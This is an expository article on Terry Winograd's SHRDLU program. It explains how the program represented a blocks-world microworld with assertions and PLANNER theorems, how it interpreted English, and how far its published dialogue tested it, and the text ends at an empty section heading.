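# SHRDLU and the difficulty of scaling hand-built models of a small world

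## Microworlds and the problem SHRDLU was built for

SHRDLU is a computer program that converses in typed English about a table of toy blocks. Terry Winograd wrote it at the end of the 1960s as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The table, the blocks and the robot hand that moves them exist only inside the computer, which draws them on a screen. A person can type "pick up a big red block", watch the hand move a green block out of the way and lift the red one, and later ask what the hand did and why. The name is a nonsense word from the keyboard of a Linotype typesetting machine, which orders letters by how often English uses them, starting with ETAOIN and then SHRDLU.

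The program could do this because Winograd had given it a hand-written model of the table. His colleagues at MIT expected to model larger subjects in a similar way, but that proved far harder than the first success suggested.

Winograd worked on SHRDLU from 1968 to 1970, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Terry Allen Winograd Papers*, and submitted it as a thesis to MIT's Department of Mathematics in August 1970. Seymour Papert supervised the thesis. The revised version, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd 1971), is the fullest account. It describes a set of programs written in LISP, a language suited to handling symbols, that ran on the PDP-10 computer of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Carl Hewitt had designed PLANNER, the language in which SHRDLU reasons about blocks, and Winograd, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak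 wrote the cut-down version that SHRDLU uses.

SHRDLU had a vocabulary of 200 English words, filled about 80,000 units of the machine's memory, and took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence. The general rules of English took up about 22,500 of those units. Knowledge of the subject, including the dictionary, took up 16,500, and the data for the particular scene on the table took up only 2,500.

### Describing a small world in statements

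A microworld is a small artificial domain whose designer has fixed in advance which objects exist, what properties they have and what can happen to them. The blocks world is a microworld of toy blocks on a table. SHRDLU's version adds pyramids, a box and the simulated hand, but nothing in it can spill or wear out, and no new objects can arrive.

To describe such a world to a computer, a programmer needs statements that are either true or false, which logicians call propositions. "Block B1 is red" is a proposition, but the command "pick up B1" is not, because it cannot be true or false. Removing the names of objects from a proposition leaves a predicate. The predicate "is red" takes one name, and "supports" takes two, in a fixed order. In the usual notation, red(B1) means that B1 is red, and supports(B1, B2) means that B1 supports B2, not that B2 supports B1.

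Even a few predicates and objects yield many propositions, and most combinations of them are impossible. With three blocks, a table and the single predicate on(x, y), each block might be on the table or on either of the other two blocks, which makes nine propositions and 2⁹ = 512 ways of marking them true or false. If every block must rest on something and has room for only one other on top, only 13 of the 512 describe possible arrangements: one with all three blocks on the table, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and six with a tower of three. To exclude the other 499, the programmer has to supply rules that someone looking at a real table doesn't need, such as that a block rests on one thing at a time and that no two blocks rest on each other.

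Knowledge representation is the choice of a form in which a program stores the information it needs, together with the means of using it. For example, a program could store the coordinates of every block and compute whether B1 supports B2 when needed. If it instead stored supports(B1, B2) directly, it could answer at once, but it would have to update the entry each time the hand moved a block. In his 1974 Tokyo lectures, published as *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd characterized the whole field of AI as the part of computer science concerned with the problem of knowledge representation.

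He illustrated the difficulty with STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964 to solve algebra word problems. STUDENT turned every sentence into an equation. It treated the phrase "the number of customers Tom gets" as a variable and could not connect it with a question about how many people buy things from Tom. The scheme worked fairly well for algebra exercises, but most facts are not equations, so a program with a wider subject needs another way to represent them.

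### Why Winograd gave the program a subject

Winograd's topic was English, but he built a model of a small world because of how earlier language programs had fared without one. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the main use of computers on human language was translation. Researchers at first expected it to require only looking up each word in a dictionary and rearranging the results to suit the grammar of the other language. Early demonstrations on chosen sentences looked promising. In January 1954, an experiment by Georgetown University and IBM produced clean English such as "TNT is produced from coal."

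Machine translation did poorly on general scientific prose. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, ALPAC (1966), printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as four systems had recently translated them. One wrote of "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the article was about cells of different tissues, and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The committee also cited a reading test on physics documents, in which readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Federal agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, according to the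 National Academies Press' edition of the report, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*.

Winograd wrote that every project had run into the same problem: "the computer didn't know what it was talking about". This was more his diagnosis than the committee's, which based its case largely on cost, speed and the quality of the output. But ALPAC did quote, with some sympathy, a similar remark by the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who said that the work had "come up against a semantic barrier" and that good translation would have to wait for a machine that could understand its text.

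The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made the argument earlier and more bluntly in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Grammar allows both, and reading more of the surrounding text does not help a machine choose. People choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

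Colleagues answered that one could simply give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought the suggestion "utterly chimerical" because it meant supplying a universal encyclopedia. He argued that what people know has no end. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such things on the spot, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer them as people do.

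Winograd added his own examples, in order of difficulty. "A message was delivered by the next visitor" and "A message was delivered by the next day" have the same grammatical shape, but a translator working into a language without a passive must treat the visitor as the one who delivers and the day as a deadline. Knowing what kinds of things visitors and days are is enough to do this. His other pair requires more knowledge. In both sentences, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration. One sentence ends "because they feared violence", the other "because they advocated revolution". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first and the women in the second. A translator into French has to decide which is meant, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they".

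The two sentences have the same grammar, and dictionary entries for "fear" and "advocate" do not show whom "they" refers to. The reader has to know that city councils care about public order and seldom favor revolution, and infer the more plausible reason for the refusal. That inference is only probable, because if the council were revolutionaries and the women were worried about the police, the second "they" could well refer to the council. The reader therefore needs to know what is usually true as well as what is always true.

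ELIZA, a well-known program of the time, seemed to get by without any of this. It imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging its user's words (Weizenbaum, 1966). It scanned each sentence for a keyword and then tried the patterns attached to that word. One pattern matched any sentence containing "you" followed later by "me", and kept the words between them. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program put "hate" into a ready-made frame and printed "What makes you think I hate you". The method works the same way whatever the words in the middle mean. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because the doctor can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. The patient supplies the missing understanding by assuming that the doctor has a reason for each question.

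Winograd showed how easily this breaks. A user who typed "I am therefore I think" would be asked how long they had been "therefore you think", and one who remarked that the prince's mother is the queen would be asked to say more about their family. He warned anyone judging a language program by its replies that a good reply may come from a special-purpose trick, a warning that also applies to SHRDLU.

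ELIZA could accept a sentence on any topic because it held no facts about any topic. Winograd instead kept Bar-Hillel's premise that understanding requires knowledge of the subject, but avoided his conclusion by choosing a subject small enough for one person to write down all the necessary facts. SHRDLU needed to know things like which block is in the box and whether a pyramid can hold anything up, rather than what councilmen want.

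### Minsky and Papert's case for starting small

Papert and Marvin Minsky, who led the laboratory, made this choice into a research program. They set it out in a funding proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US defense agency that supported them. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that it had become almost routine to write programs for hard technical problems if the necessary knowledge came in a restricted form. On problems that required some grasp of space, time or people's desires, the programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

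A year later, in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) distinguished two responses. One is to look for more power, in the form of better general methods of deduction or search that work on any body of facts. The other is to look for better ways of organizing particular knowledge. They favored the second, while admitting that the contrast was something of a caricature. Their evidence was that general theorem-proving programs did a presentable job on a small, carefully chosen set of facts but ground to "an exponential stop" as the set grew.

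Minsky and Papert based their argument for microworlds on how an engineer works. To analyze a vibrating structure, he first pretends that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. He keeps the model because he recognizes this result as the sign of a resonance near that frequency in the real structure. He then builds a second model with damping, uses it only near that frequency, and obtains two finite resonances close together. Each model is a "fairyland", in which "almost every statement about them would be literally false" of the real world, but both are useful. Minsky and Papert concluded that intelligence depends on having many such simplified models and knowing how to use them. They planned to build collections of knowledge for several microworlds, "ultimately to learn how to knit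 them together". Simple solutions from one microworld would serve as rough plans for more sophisticated systems and as starting points for programs that learn.

Minsky and Papert wrote that to understand the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into dropping its meat, a machine would need a small theory of flattery, which in turn requires some notion of purpose and of statements made for reasons other than telling the truth. The list of such things looks endless at first, they wrote, but "It is only large." They were convinced, without having counted, that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with the equivalent of "less than a million statements", which would take many person-years to assemble. Past some threshold, the system would extend its own knowledge by reading, arguing and experimenting. They also said that no one should start the large project before there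 were convincing prototypes, and in 1971 they added that putting the knowledge into a massive database without organizing it would not work.

The engineer's example supports less than Minsky and Papert concluded from it. He can safely use a false model because he knows not to trust its results at other frequencies and can compare the equations with a real structure. A program confined to the blocks world has neither advantage. None of the models includes the skill of choosing among them or noticing when the current one no longer fits. Minsky and Papert treated this skill as a central problem for AI, but a single microworld, however well made, gives no practice at it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later objected that everyday understanding does not consist of such separable pieces.

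### Games, simulations and airline timetables

A game such as chess is as closed as the blocks world, with fixed pieces and moves, and AI researchers had worked on games from the start. Minsky and Papert thought blocks and children's stories were better suited to their purpose than puzzles, games and theorem-proving. A chess program needs little more than an opponent and a definition of winning. A conversation about blocks uses words like "support", "inside", "before" and "because" in roughly their ordinary senses, so a program has to deal with a small sample of everyday meaning.

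Winograd said he intended the blocks world less as a realistic simulation of a robot than as a way of giving the program a world about which one can say many kinds of things. A simulation can be checked for accuracy against the real system it represents, and the blocks world would fail that check. The simulated hand never fumbles, and the program does not have to work out from a camera image where the blocks are, because Winograd assumed some sort of robot "eye" and supplied the positions.

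A microworld is easy to confuse with a narrow real domain, such as airline timetables, but nothing exists in a microworld beyond what its designer put there. Its description therefore cannot be incomplete or out of date unless the program makes a mistake in its records. William Woods's LUNAR system, which he developed between 1967 and 1972, dealt with a narrow real domain. It answered geologists' English questions about moon rock samples, such as the average concentration of aluminum in a certain type of rock. According to Winograd, it drew on a large number of samples but only a few kinds of information about each, so its range of questions was also fairly limited. Yet the rocks exist apart from the database, so an entry can be wrong and a geologist can check it against the sample. A timetable also covers only a few kinds of fact, but fog can close an airport, and a traveler may ask whether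 forty minutes is long enough to change planes with two small children. The designer of a timetable program has to decide what to leave out, and what is left out still affects the flights.

Winograd did not think his methods were limited to blocks. He wrote that the language programs "do not depend on any special subject matter" and reported that they had already been adapted to other uses. He also expected that a person could teach the system a new subject without worrying about how the system would use the knowledge. The grammar may be independent of subject matter, but this is much less clear for the model of the table, with its few kinds of object and its complete list of possible events. It is hard to tell which features of the method depended on the domain being small.

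## How SHRDLU described its world in explicit statements

An explicit propositional model describes a domain in separate statements, each true or false, with written rules for deriving or changing them. The designer first chooses a vocabulary of names and predicates. A state of the domain is then the set S of statements in that vocabulary that are true at a given moment. Derivation rules produce further statements from those in S. For example, if block x is on block y and y is on block z, then x is above z. Change rules specify how each action changes S. An action that makes the statements in a set D false and those in a set A true turns S into (S − D) ∪ A.

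For the model to be explicit, a person must also be able to read each statement and rule by itself and see what it implies, without running the program. If the domain is closed, so that the model lists everything that exists and matters, the designer can add the convention that any statement neither in S nor derivable from it is false.

SHRDLU's facts about the table fit this definition well, but its rules fit less well because Winograd wrote most of them as small programs. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* describes the program's world model as a symbolic description rather than a spatial one. SHRDLU reasons with this description, not with the picture on the screen.

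### The starting scene

Winograd printed the facts with which his sample conversation begins. The list has 73 entries, which he called assertions. An assertion is one stored statement about particular things. It opens with the name of a relation or property and continues with the things concerned, so that "B1 is red" becomes (COLOR B1 RED). Without the punctuation marks that Winograd put in front of names, the nine kinds of entry look like this:

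| Example | Meaning | Entries of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| (IS B1 BLOCK) | B1 is a block | 21 |
| (COLOR B1 RED) | B1 is red | 10 |
| (SHAPE B2 POINTED) | B2 is pointed | 8 |
| (AT B2 (100 100 100)) | B2 is at this position | 9 |
| (SUPPORT B1 B2) | B1 supports B2 | 9 |
| (CLEARTOP B2) | nothing is on top of B2 | 5 |
| (MANIP B1) | the hand can pick up B1 | 8 |
| (CONTAIN BOX B4) | B4 is in the box | 1 |
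| (CALL FRIEND YOU) | the word for the person typing is "you" | 2 |

The scene has eight toys (five blocks and three pyramids), named B1 to B7 and B10. The IS entries give each thing its basic noun, which SHRDLU needs when it mentions objects in its English replies. B5 is red, pointed and a pyramid, and a person would call it "the red pyramid". Writing (PYRAMID B5) would not have shown which of these properties to use as the noun. Thirteen of the IS entries cover the toys, the box, the table, the hand, the robot and the person typing. The other eight classify the colors and shapes themselves, as in (IS RED COLOR). A user can therefore make a block mauve without programming, by adding one assertion that mauve is a color and another that the block is mauve.

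A position is written as three numbers, each from 0 to 1200, that give its distance right, back and up from the front lower left corner of the scene. Winograd chose 1200 to suit the display. An AT entry gives the position of an object's front lower left corner. B1 is at (100 100 0), on the table, and B2 is at (100 100 100), directly on top of B1.

Each toy has one SUPPORT entry, and so does the box. The table holds up the box and the blocks B1, B3, B6 and B10. The other toys rest on B1, B3 and B6, and in the box. Each of the five toys with nothing on it has a CLEARTOP entry. No entry gives a block's weight or material, so no rule in the program can depend on either.

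Winograd did not assume that people keep such lists in their heads. He described human knowledge as incomplete, redundant and often inconsistent, with no set of basic concepts that could define all the others. He compared the program's concepts to forces in physics. Nobody observes gravity directly, but postulating it lets physicists write equations that predict events. He thought a concept belonged in the model if it was useful there. A predicate for "old" adds no information beyond a person's age, but it is useful if many other facts about people refer to it. A predicate for people who weigh between 178 and 181 pounds would be absurd.

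### Stored and computed facts

Many of the 73 entries are redundant. A program could work out from the objects' positions and sizes which objects support which, and from that which tops are clear. SHRDLU stores these facts anyway because it needs them constantly when it decides how to move things, so it has to update them after almost every move.

Whenever a toy gets a new position, a small program in SHRDLU looks up what now supports it. If the supporter is the box, or another toy already in the box, the program adds a CONTAIN entry recording that the box contains the toy. A pyramid on a block in the box is therefore in the box too. Another small program deletes the old CONTAIN entry when the toy leaves its place.

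Other relations are easy to compute and not needed often enough to be worth storing. SHRDLU has no entries for "to the right of", "behind" or "above", and compares the coordinates of the two objects when a question involves one of these relations. It has no separate relations for "left of" or "below", since "B1 is below B2" means the same as "B2 is above B1". To find out whether one object is on another in the looser sense, with other blocks in between, it follows the chain of SUPPORT entries. The printed list gives no sizes, but SHRDLU has them, and it keeps an extra table of sizes and positions to find empty space quickly.

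Comparisons show most clearly why a program cannot store everything that is true. Winograd estimated that ten objects would require almost 400 stored facts about which is taller, wider, longer or bigger than another. Ten objects make 90 ordered pairs, and comparing each pair on those four measures gives 360. SHRDLU instead computes each comparison on request from the two objects' dimensions. For "bigger", it adds up height, width and length. By this measure, a tower of 100 by 100 by 300 is exactly as big as a block of 150 by 150 by 200, although the block has 50% more volume. Winograd noted that one could easily replace the sum with something closer to human judgment. SHRDLU counts an object as "big" if it is bigger than one of 200 by 200 by 200, meaning that its dimensions add up to more than 600.

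SHRDLU represents the past in the same way. Its clock starts at 0 and advances by one each time something moves. When it puts B1 on B2, it stores an assertion such as (PUTON E1 B1 B2), where E1 names the event, and records with that name when the event started and ended and which larger goal it served. It does not store such a record every time the hand picks something up. To answer a question about a pickup, it infers that the hand must have picked the object up before putting it down somewhere. SHRDLU also keeps a list of every place each object has moved to. From this list it can compute whether B1 was on B2 at any earlier moment, without storing a copy of the whole scene each time.

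### PLANNER's theorems

SHRDLU reasons in a language called PLANNER, in which a theorem is a small program that specifies how to establish a statement or reach a goal. Unlike a mathematical theorem, it has not been proved.

A consequent theorem runs when PLANNER has a goal that matches the theorem's pattern. Winograd's introductory example starts with the assertion (HUMAN TURING) and a theorem for the pattern (FALLIBLE X), where X can stand for anything. The theorem's only step is the new goal (HUMAN X). If a user gives PLANNER the goal (FALLIBLE TURING), it first searches the assertions and finds no match. It then searches for a theorem with a matching pattern, sets X to TURING and tries the goal (HUMAN TURING). That assertion exists, so both goals succeed.

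A goal can also contain an unknown. Suppose the data base includes two more assertions, that Socrates is human and that he is Greek, and a user asks for something that is both fallible and Greek. PLANNER may try Turing first. Turing is fallible, but PLANNER finds no assertion that he is Greek and no theorem that can establish it. PLANNER then backtracks. It automatically returns to its last choice, which was Turing, cancels whatever it has added or removed since then, and picks Socrates instead.

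Because PLANNER finds theorems by their patterns, one theorem can use another without naming it. For example, a theorem about building houses might need to establish that a beam is sturdy. If a programmer later adds a better test for sturdiness, the house theorem can use it without being changed. A programmer can also attach advice to a goal, saying which theorems to try first or which are the only ones to try. In the simplified theorems that Winograd printed for the blocks world, nearly every goal that involves moving something names the theorem to use. This saves searching, but PLANNER will not try a new method for such a goal until someone adds its name to the advice.

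An antecedent theorem runs when a new assertion arrives. If someone tells the program that a certain person likes poetry, an antecedent theorem can immediately add that the person is human, because other theorems will often use that fact. Winograd wrote that it would be silly to add that the person has a spleen, since there are countless such facts and hardly anything depends on them. The programmer therefore has to judge which consequences are worth drawing in advance. An erasing theorem similarly runs when an assertion is removed. SHRDLU uses both kinds to keep its SUPPORT, CLEARTOP and CONTAIN entries up to date.

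Theorems can change the data base as well as consult it. Winograd's simplest example is a theorem for putting X on Y. PLANNER finds the thing Z that X is on, erases (ON X Z) and adds (ON X Y). This theorem fits the definition of a change rule, with on(X, Z) as the set D and on(X, Y) as the set A.

PLANNER's way of handling "not" depends on the domain being closed. It treats "not P" as established if it tries to establish P and fails. Winograd gave the example of a search for nations that have never fought a war. PLANNER takes each nation in turn, looks for a war it fought in, and lists the nation if it finds none. If the records are incomplete, the list will include any nation whose wars were all left out.

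### Grasping B1 when the hand is full

Suppose the hand is holding B2, a green block B7 is on B1, and SHRDLU gets the goal (GRASP B1). PLANNER works out the whole sequence of movements before the hand on the screen moves.

1. PLANNER runs the theorem for GRASP. It first looks for (MANIP B1), since the hand cannot pick up things like the table, and finds it.
2. It checks whether the hand is already grasping B1. It is not, but PLANNER finds (GRASPING B2), and so takes up the goal (GET-RID-OF B2).
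3. The easiest way to get rid of something is to put it on the table. The theorem for GET-RID-OF therefore leads to the goal (PUTON B2 TABLE), for which PLANNER has to find a large enough empty space. In Winograd's example, the space has its corner at (453 201 0).
4. The theorem for PUT requires the hand to be grasping B2, which it already is. PLANNER then calculates where the hand has to go. The hand holds an object by the center of its top, so to set the corner down at (453 201 0) it must move to (553 301 100), which is 100 units farther right, back and up. There it lets go. The theorem for letting go fails unless something supports the object, but here the table does.
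5. The hand is now empty, and PLANNER returns to the theorem for GRASP, which next requires (CLEARTOP B1). Since B7 is on B1, no such assertion exists. PLANNER runs the theorem for CLEARTOP, finds that B1 supports B7, and takes up the goal (GET-RID-OF B7).
6. This leads again to the theorems for PUTON and PUT. This time the hand is not yet grasping the object, so PLANNER runs the theorem for GRASP a second time, now for B7, while the first run is still waiting. B7 has a clear top and the hand is empty, so the hand can go to B7, take hold of it, carry it to a free place on the table and let go.
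7. PLANNER checks B1 once more, finds nothing on it and adds (CLEARTOP B1). The hand moves to the center of B1's top, and PLANNER adds (GRASPING B1).

When PLANNER calculates the hand's movement in step 4, five goals are open at once, from grasping B1 down to moving the hand to (553 301 100), and each serves the one above it. SHRDLU uses records of these goals to answer "why" questions. When asked why it put B2 on the table, SHRDLU looks one goal higher and replies that it did so to get rid of B2.

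Each instruction in the finished plan tells the hand to move to a point, grasp, or let go. Grasping B1 takes eight instructions with the simplified theorems that Winograd printed. If B2's new place on the table later turns out to be in the way, PLANNER returns to that choice and tries another place, or puts B2 on top of something else.

In SHRDLU, a few short theorems that call one another cover a very large number of arrangements. Winograd's theorem for grasping, for example, does not list situations such as a full hand and a covered block. Its step for clearing the top of a block repeats until nothing is left there, so the theorem would work just as well with four blocks stacked on B1.

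### Simplifications that kept the model small

The theorems can be this short because Winograd left out most of what makes real blocks difficult to handle.

SHRDLU begins with complete information about the shape, size, color and position of every object, so it can treat a failed search as proof that something is false, count things, and answer questions containing "every" or "no". In the sample conversation, the person typing claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box at a certain moment. SHRDLU replied that there had been only four and listed them. According to Winograd, the program checks such claims because it has complete information about basic properties such as location. It had no complete list of who owned what, so it accepted what the person said about ownership.

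Objects in the scene never rotate, and their edges stay parallel to the three axes. Three numbers for position and three for size therefore define the space an object needs. Two such spaces overlap only if they overlap along all three axes, which a program can check with a few comparisons. If a block could turn, its description would also need an angle, and the program would have to account for edges that weren't parallel to the axes when looking for empty space.

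Each object has exactly one supporter, which is whatever lies directly under its center of gravity at the level of its bottom face. Winograd called this an extreme simplification, since by this rule a simple bridge has no support. The middle of the bridge is above the gap, where there is nothing at the right height. The advantage is that when an object moves, SHRDLU only has to remove one SUPPORT entry and add another.

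SHRDLU's hand is a magnet. It can pick up any toy from above, so it needs no room beside the toy for fingers, and the toy cannot slip. To grasp an object, the program only sets an indicator, and the object then moves with the hand. Because there is only one hand, Winograd could shorten the relation "SHRDLU is grasping B2" to "grasping B2".

The hand picks up a toy only after clearing its top, so it never carries one toy on top of another. The box can hold several toys, but it has no MANIP entry, and the hand cannot move it. Each trip of the hand therefore changes the position of at most one toy, so SHRDLU only has to correct the entries that mention that toy and the CLEARTOP entries of the objects it was taken from and placed on. If the hand could push the box across the table, SHRDLU would also have to work out new positions for everything inside.

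Only the hand changes anything in SHRDLU's world, and it acts only through three basic instructions. Blocks do not fall, and nobody else moves them. SHRDLU can therefore reconstruct any earlier scene from the record of its own actions. Winograd wrote that the basic instructions could in theory be sent directly to a physical robot. But if a real magnet dropped a block partway through a move, the data base would still contain the assertion that the hand was grasping it, and SHRDLU could not detect the mistake.

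### Declarative and procedural representation

A declarative representation stores knowledge as statements of fact and relies on a general method to decide how to use them. A procedural representation stores knowledge as instructions for doing something. SHRDLU's assertions are declarative, and its theorems are mostly procedural.

Winograd explained the difference with a rule for judging theses: a thesis is acceptable if it is long or if it contains a persuasive argument. In logical notation, this is:

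∀x [thesis(x) ∧ (long(x) ∨ ∃y (contains(x, y) ∧ argument(y) ∧ persuasive(y))) → acceptable(x)]

The formula means that any thesis is acceptable if it is long or contains a persuasive argument. It gives the conditions for acceptability but not the order in which to check them. A person judging a thesis would check its length before reading it, and might look at the table of contents to avoid counting the pages.

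Winograd's PLANNER version includes advice on how to proceed. PLANNER first confirms that the thing is a thesis. Then it tries to establish that the thesis is long, first from the table of contents and then by counting pages. Only if both attempts fail does it look for arguments, and it considers only those it already knows are in the thesis. Winograd thought that most earlier theorem-proving programs got bogged down in searching because they left out this kind of knowledge.

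An instruction also has to specify when the program should use a fact. Winograd observed that "All humans are fallible" is unambiguous as a statement but ambiguous as an instruction. A program could use it when it needs to know whether someone is fallible, or it could add that someone is fallible as soon as it learns that they are human. The two are logically equivalent, but the second fills the data base with conclusions that nobody may ever need. The programmer has to choose one or write both.

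This choice loses some of the content of the original statement. "All humans are fallible" also implies that anything infallible is not human, but the consequent theorem for FALLIBLE cannot be used to reach that conclusion, because it runs only when the goal is to show that something is fallible. Some theorems are neither true nor false. When the person in the sample conversation typed that they didn't like anything that supports a pyramid, SHRDLU turned the sentence into a theorem that works as an instruction. If PLANNER is trying to show that the person likes an object and finds that the object supports a pyramid, it stops trying.

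The contrast is one of degree, because PLANNER lets the programmer choose the balance. A theorem can be almost the same as a logical formula, with no advice in it, or it can dictate every step. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, compared the major language programs of the time partly by asking whether procedural or static representations were easier to understand.

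SHRDLU's facts about the table are an explicit propositional model by the definition at the start of this section. A person can read (SUPPORT B1 B2), check it against the screen and correct it without changing anything else. But the program's general knowledge about support is in its theorems and the LISP functions they use, so a person has to read these and work out what they would do.

Winograd explained that SHRDLU had no way of looking into its own procedures, although these ultimately determined what it could do. In the sample conversation, the person asked whether a block can support a pyramid, and SHRDLU replied that it can, because it found an example in the scene. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU found no example and answered that it didn't know. Told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and reported that it couldn't. Its procedures for moving blocks took into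 account that a pyramid cannot hold anything up, but this fact was not among the statements SHRDLU could use to answer a question.

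## What SHRDLU could do, and how far that was tested

A person using SHRDLU types English and never sees the program's assertions or theorems. The program has to turn each sentence into a goal for PLANNER or an addition to the data base. Winograd published a long sample dialogue in which SHRDLU does this without a failure, and most later opinions of the program are based on it.

### From a sentence to a search

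Winograd thought that understanding does not divide into separate stages for grammar, meaning and reasoning. SHRDLU checks each phrase as soon as its grammar programs have found it, first for whether the phrase could mean anything and then, where possible, for whether it agrees with the data base. He compared a sentence in which a man gives "the house plants" to charity with one in which he gives "the boy plants to water". A program that used word order alone might group "boy plants" in the same way as "house plants" and only later run into trouble, whereas a program that checks meaning along the way drops the grouping at once, because there are no boy plants.

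Winograd took his approach to grammar from M. A. K. Halliday, a linguist at the University of London, who described sentences by the choices a speaker makes in building them. A sentence is a command, a statement or a question, and a question either asks for a yes or no or contains a word such as "which" or "why". "Sally saw the squirrel" and "Did Sally see the squirrel?" differ in only one feature. SHRDLU's grammar programs label each phrase with its features, and the programs that work out meaning read these labels directly.

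The dictionary supplies the meanings of words, often as small programs that choose between senses. "In" means "contained in" when the object is hollow, like a box, but "part of" when the object is a stack, as in "the red block in the tall stack". Sorting things into rough categories is enough to make this choice, and to distinguish "The red block supports the pyramid" from "The red bloc supports Egypt", since a block is a physical object and a bloc is a political one. Categories are not enough to interpret "one" in "pick up the green one", so its program has to search earlier sentences for the kind of object the person has in mind.

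SHRDLU can also use deduction to decide the grammar of a sentence. Late in the dialogue, the person types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean that the pyramid is already on a block and has to go into the box, or that it has to go onto a block that is in the box. If the grammar programs take "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase, SHRDLU looks for a particular blue pyramid that is on a block, because the phrase begins with "the". The blue pyramid is on the floor of the box, so the search fails. That leaves "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "the block in the box" as the place to put it. The box contains a blue block, and the hand puts the pyramid on top of it.

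The grammar also allows two readings of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, and choosing between them takes knowledge. But his reader has to know how big pens and toy boxes usually are, while SHRDLU only has to consult a complete list of what is on one table. If the blue pyramid had been on a block outside an empty box, the sentence about the pyramid would have had the other meaning. If the pyramid had been on one block while a second block was in the box, both readings would have fit the scene.

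Interpreting a pronoun requires grammar, word meanings and deduction together. In his 1973 account, Winograd described several kinds of knowledge that limit what a pronoun can refer to. In "Arthur wants to see him", the grammar rules out Arthur, and "him" has to refer to someone the speaker regards as animate and male. Because of the way people organize conversation, a pronoun also refers more often to the subject of the previous sentence than to a noun buried deep inside it. Social custom helps in Winograd's example of Sam and Bill, who hoped to treat some girls to a movie, "but they didn't have any money". A reader takes "they" to be Sam and Bill because the person who invites usually pays.

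In one exchange in the dialogue, SHRDLU relies on how people ask questions to work out what "it" refers to. The person asks whether "the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports" supports anything green. SHRDLU has to find the tallest pyramid, then the object under it, and then the shortest thing resting on that object. It replies that this thing does support something green, the green pyramid. The person then asks, "what color is it?" The green pyramid is the most recent candidate for "it", but nobody asks the color of something that the last reply called green. SHRDLU therefore states that it takes "it" to mean the shortest thing, and answers that the color is red. Winograd noted that the program would have chosen the green pyramid if the person had asked about size.

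A rule like this one is about conversation and would work just as well for another subject. Much of the program was like this. Of the roughly 80,000 units of memory, the grammar used 7,300 and the programs for interpreting English constructions used 15,200. The dictionary used 7,700, or nearly 40 for each of its 200 words. All the theorems about blocks used 8,800, and the assertions about the scene used only about 1,300. In 1973 Winograd gave the program's size as about 100,000 units and its response time as 10 or 15 seconds. He had earlier given the response time as 5 to 20 seconds.

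### The published dialogue

In the 1973 version of the dialogue, the person types 44 numbered lines. The second is "grasp the pyramid". There are three pyramids, so SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which one the person means. Three lines later the person asks what is holding up "the pyramid", and SHRDLU answers, because it has just listed the blue pyramid among the contents of the box and it is now clear which pyramid the person means. The opening command doesn't cause this problem because it refers to "a big red block", and any big red block will do.

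When the person asked whether the table could pick up blocks, SHRDLU answered no without searching the scene, because its rules for "pick up" only allowed something animate to do it. Its answers about which shapes can support which depended on finding an example, so it had no answer to whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. It answered yes about a block supporting a pyramid only because a pyramid happened to be standing on a block at that moment, even though it could have made an example itself in a single move.

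The most impressive passage is a chain of questions about SHRDLU's reasons for its actions. While building a stack, SHRDLU has moved a small green pyramid off the red cube. The person asks when it picked the pyramid up, and SHRDLU says it did so while stacking up three blocks. The person then asks why five times. SHRDLU's first four answers are to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, and to stack up the three blocks. Its last answer is "because you asked me to".

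SHRDLU answers the "why" questions by following PLANNER's record of goals upward from one grasp to the original command. When the person asks how it built the stack, it goes down a level and lists the main steps. The record shows what the program did and which goal each action served, but not the wording of the request.

SHRDLU also detects a false assumption in a question. The person names the biggest block "superblock" and asks why SHRDLU dropped it. SHRDLU had picked the block up but has no record of dropping anything, so it answers that it can't explain a non-existent event. Winograd had written special checks for such questions.

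Near the end, the person begins a question with "does a steeple", and SHRDLU interrupts to say it doesn't know the word. The person defines a steeple as a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU reports that the scene contains no steeples. When told to build one, it clears off a large green cube, stacks the two cubes and sets the tall red pyramid on top. SHRDLU uses the same definition to recognize steeples and to build them. The definition doesn't mention that the pyramid has to go on top, but the stacking procedures already put nothing on pyramids. The person could define "steeple" only because SHRDLU's vocabulary already included every word in the definition.

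The dialogue closes with "thank you" and "you're welcome!". The second phrase is a stock reply to an idiom, as simple as anything in ELIZA, but in the transcript it looks no different from the replies that took several steps of deduction. Readers can tell the two kinds apart because Winograd described the programs behind them. They can't tell from the transcript alone which replies would still have worked if the inputs had been worded differently.

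### What SHRDLU knew about owning things

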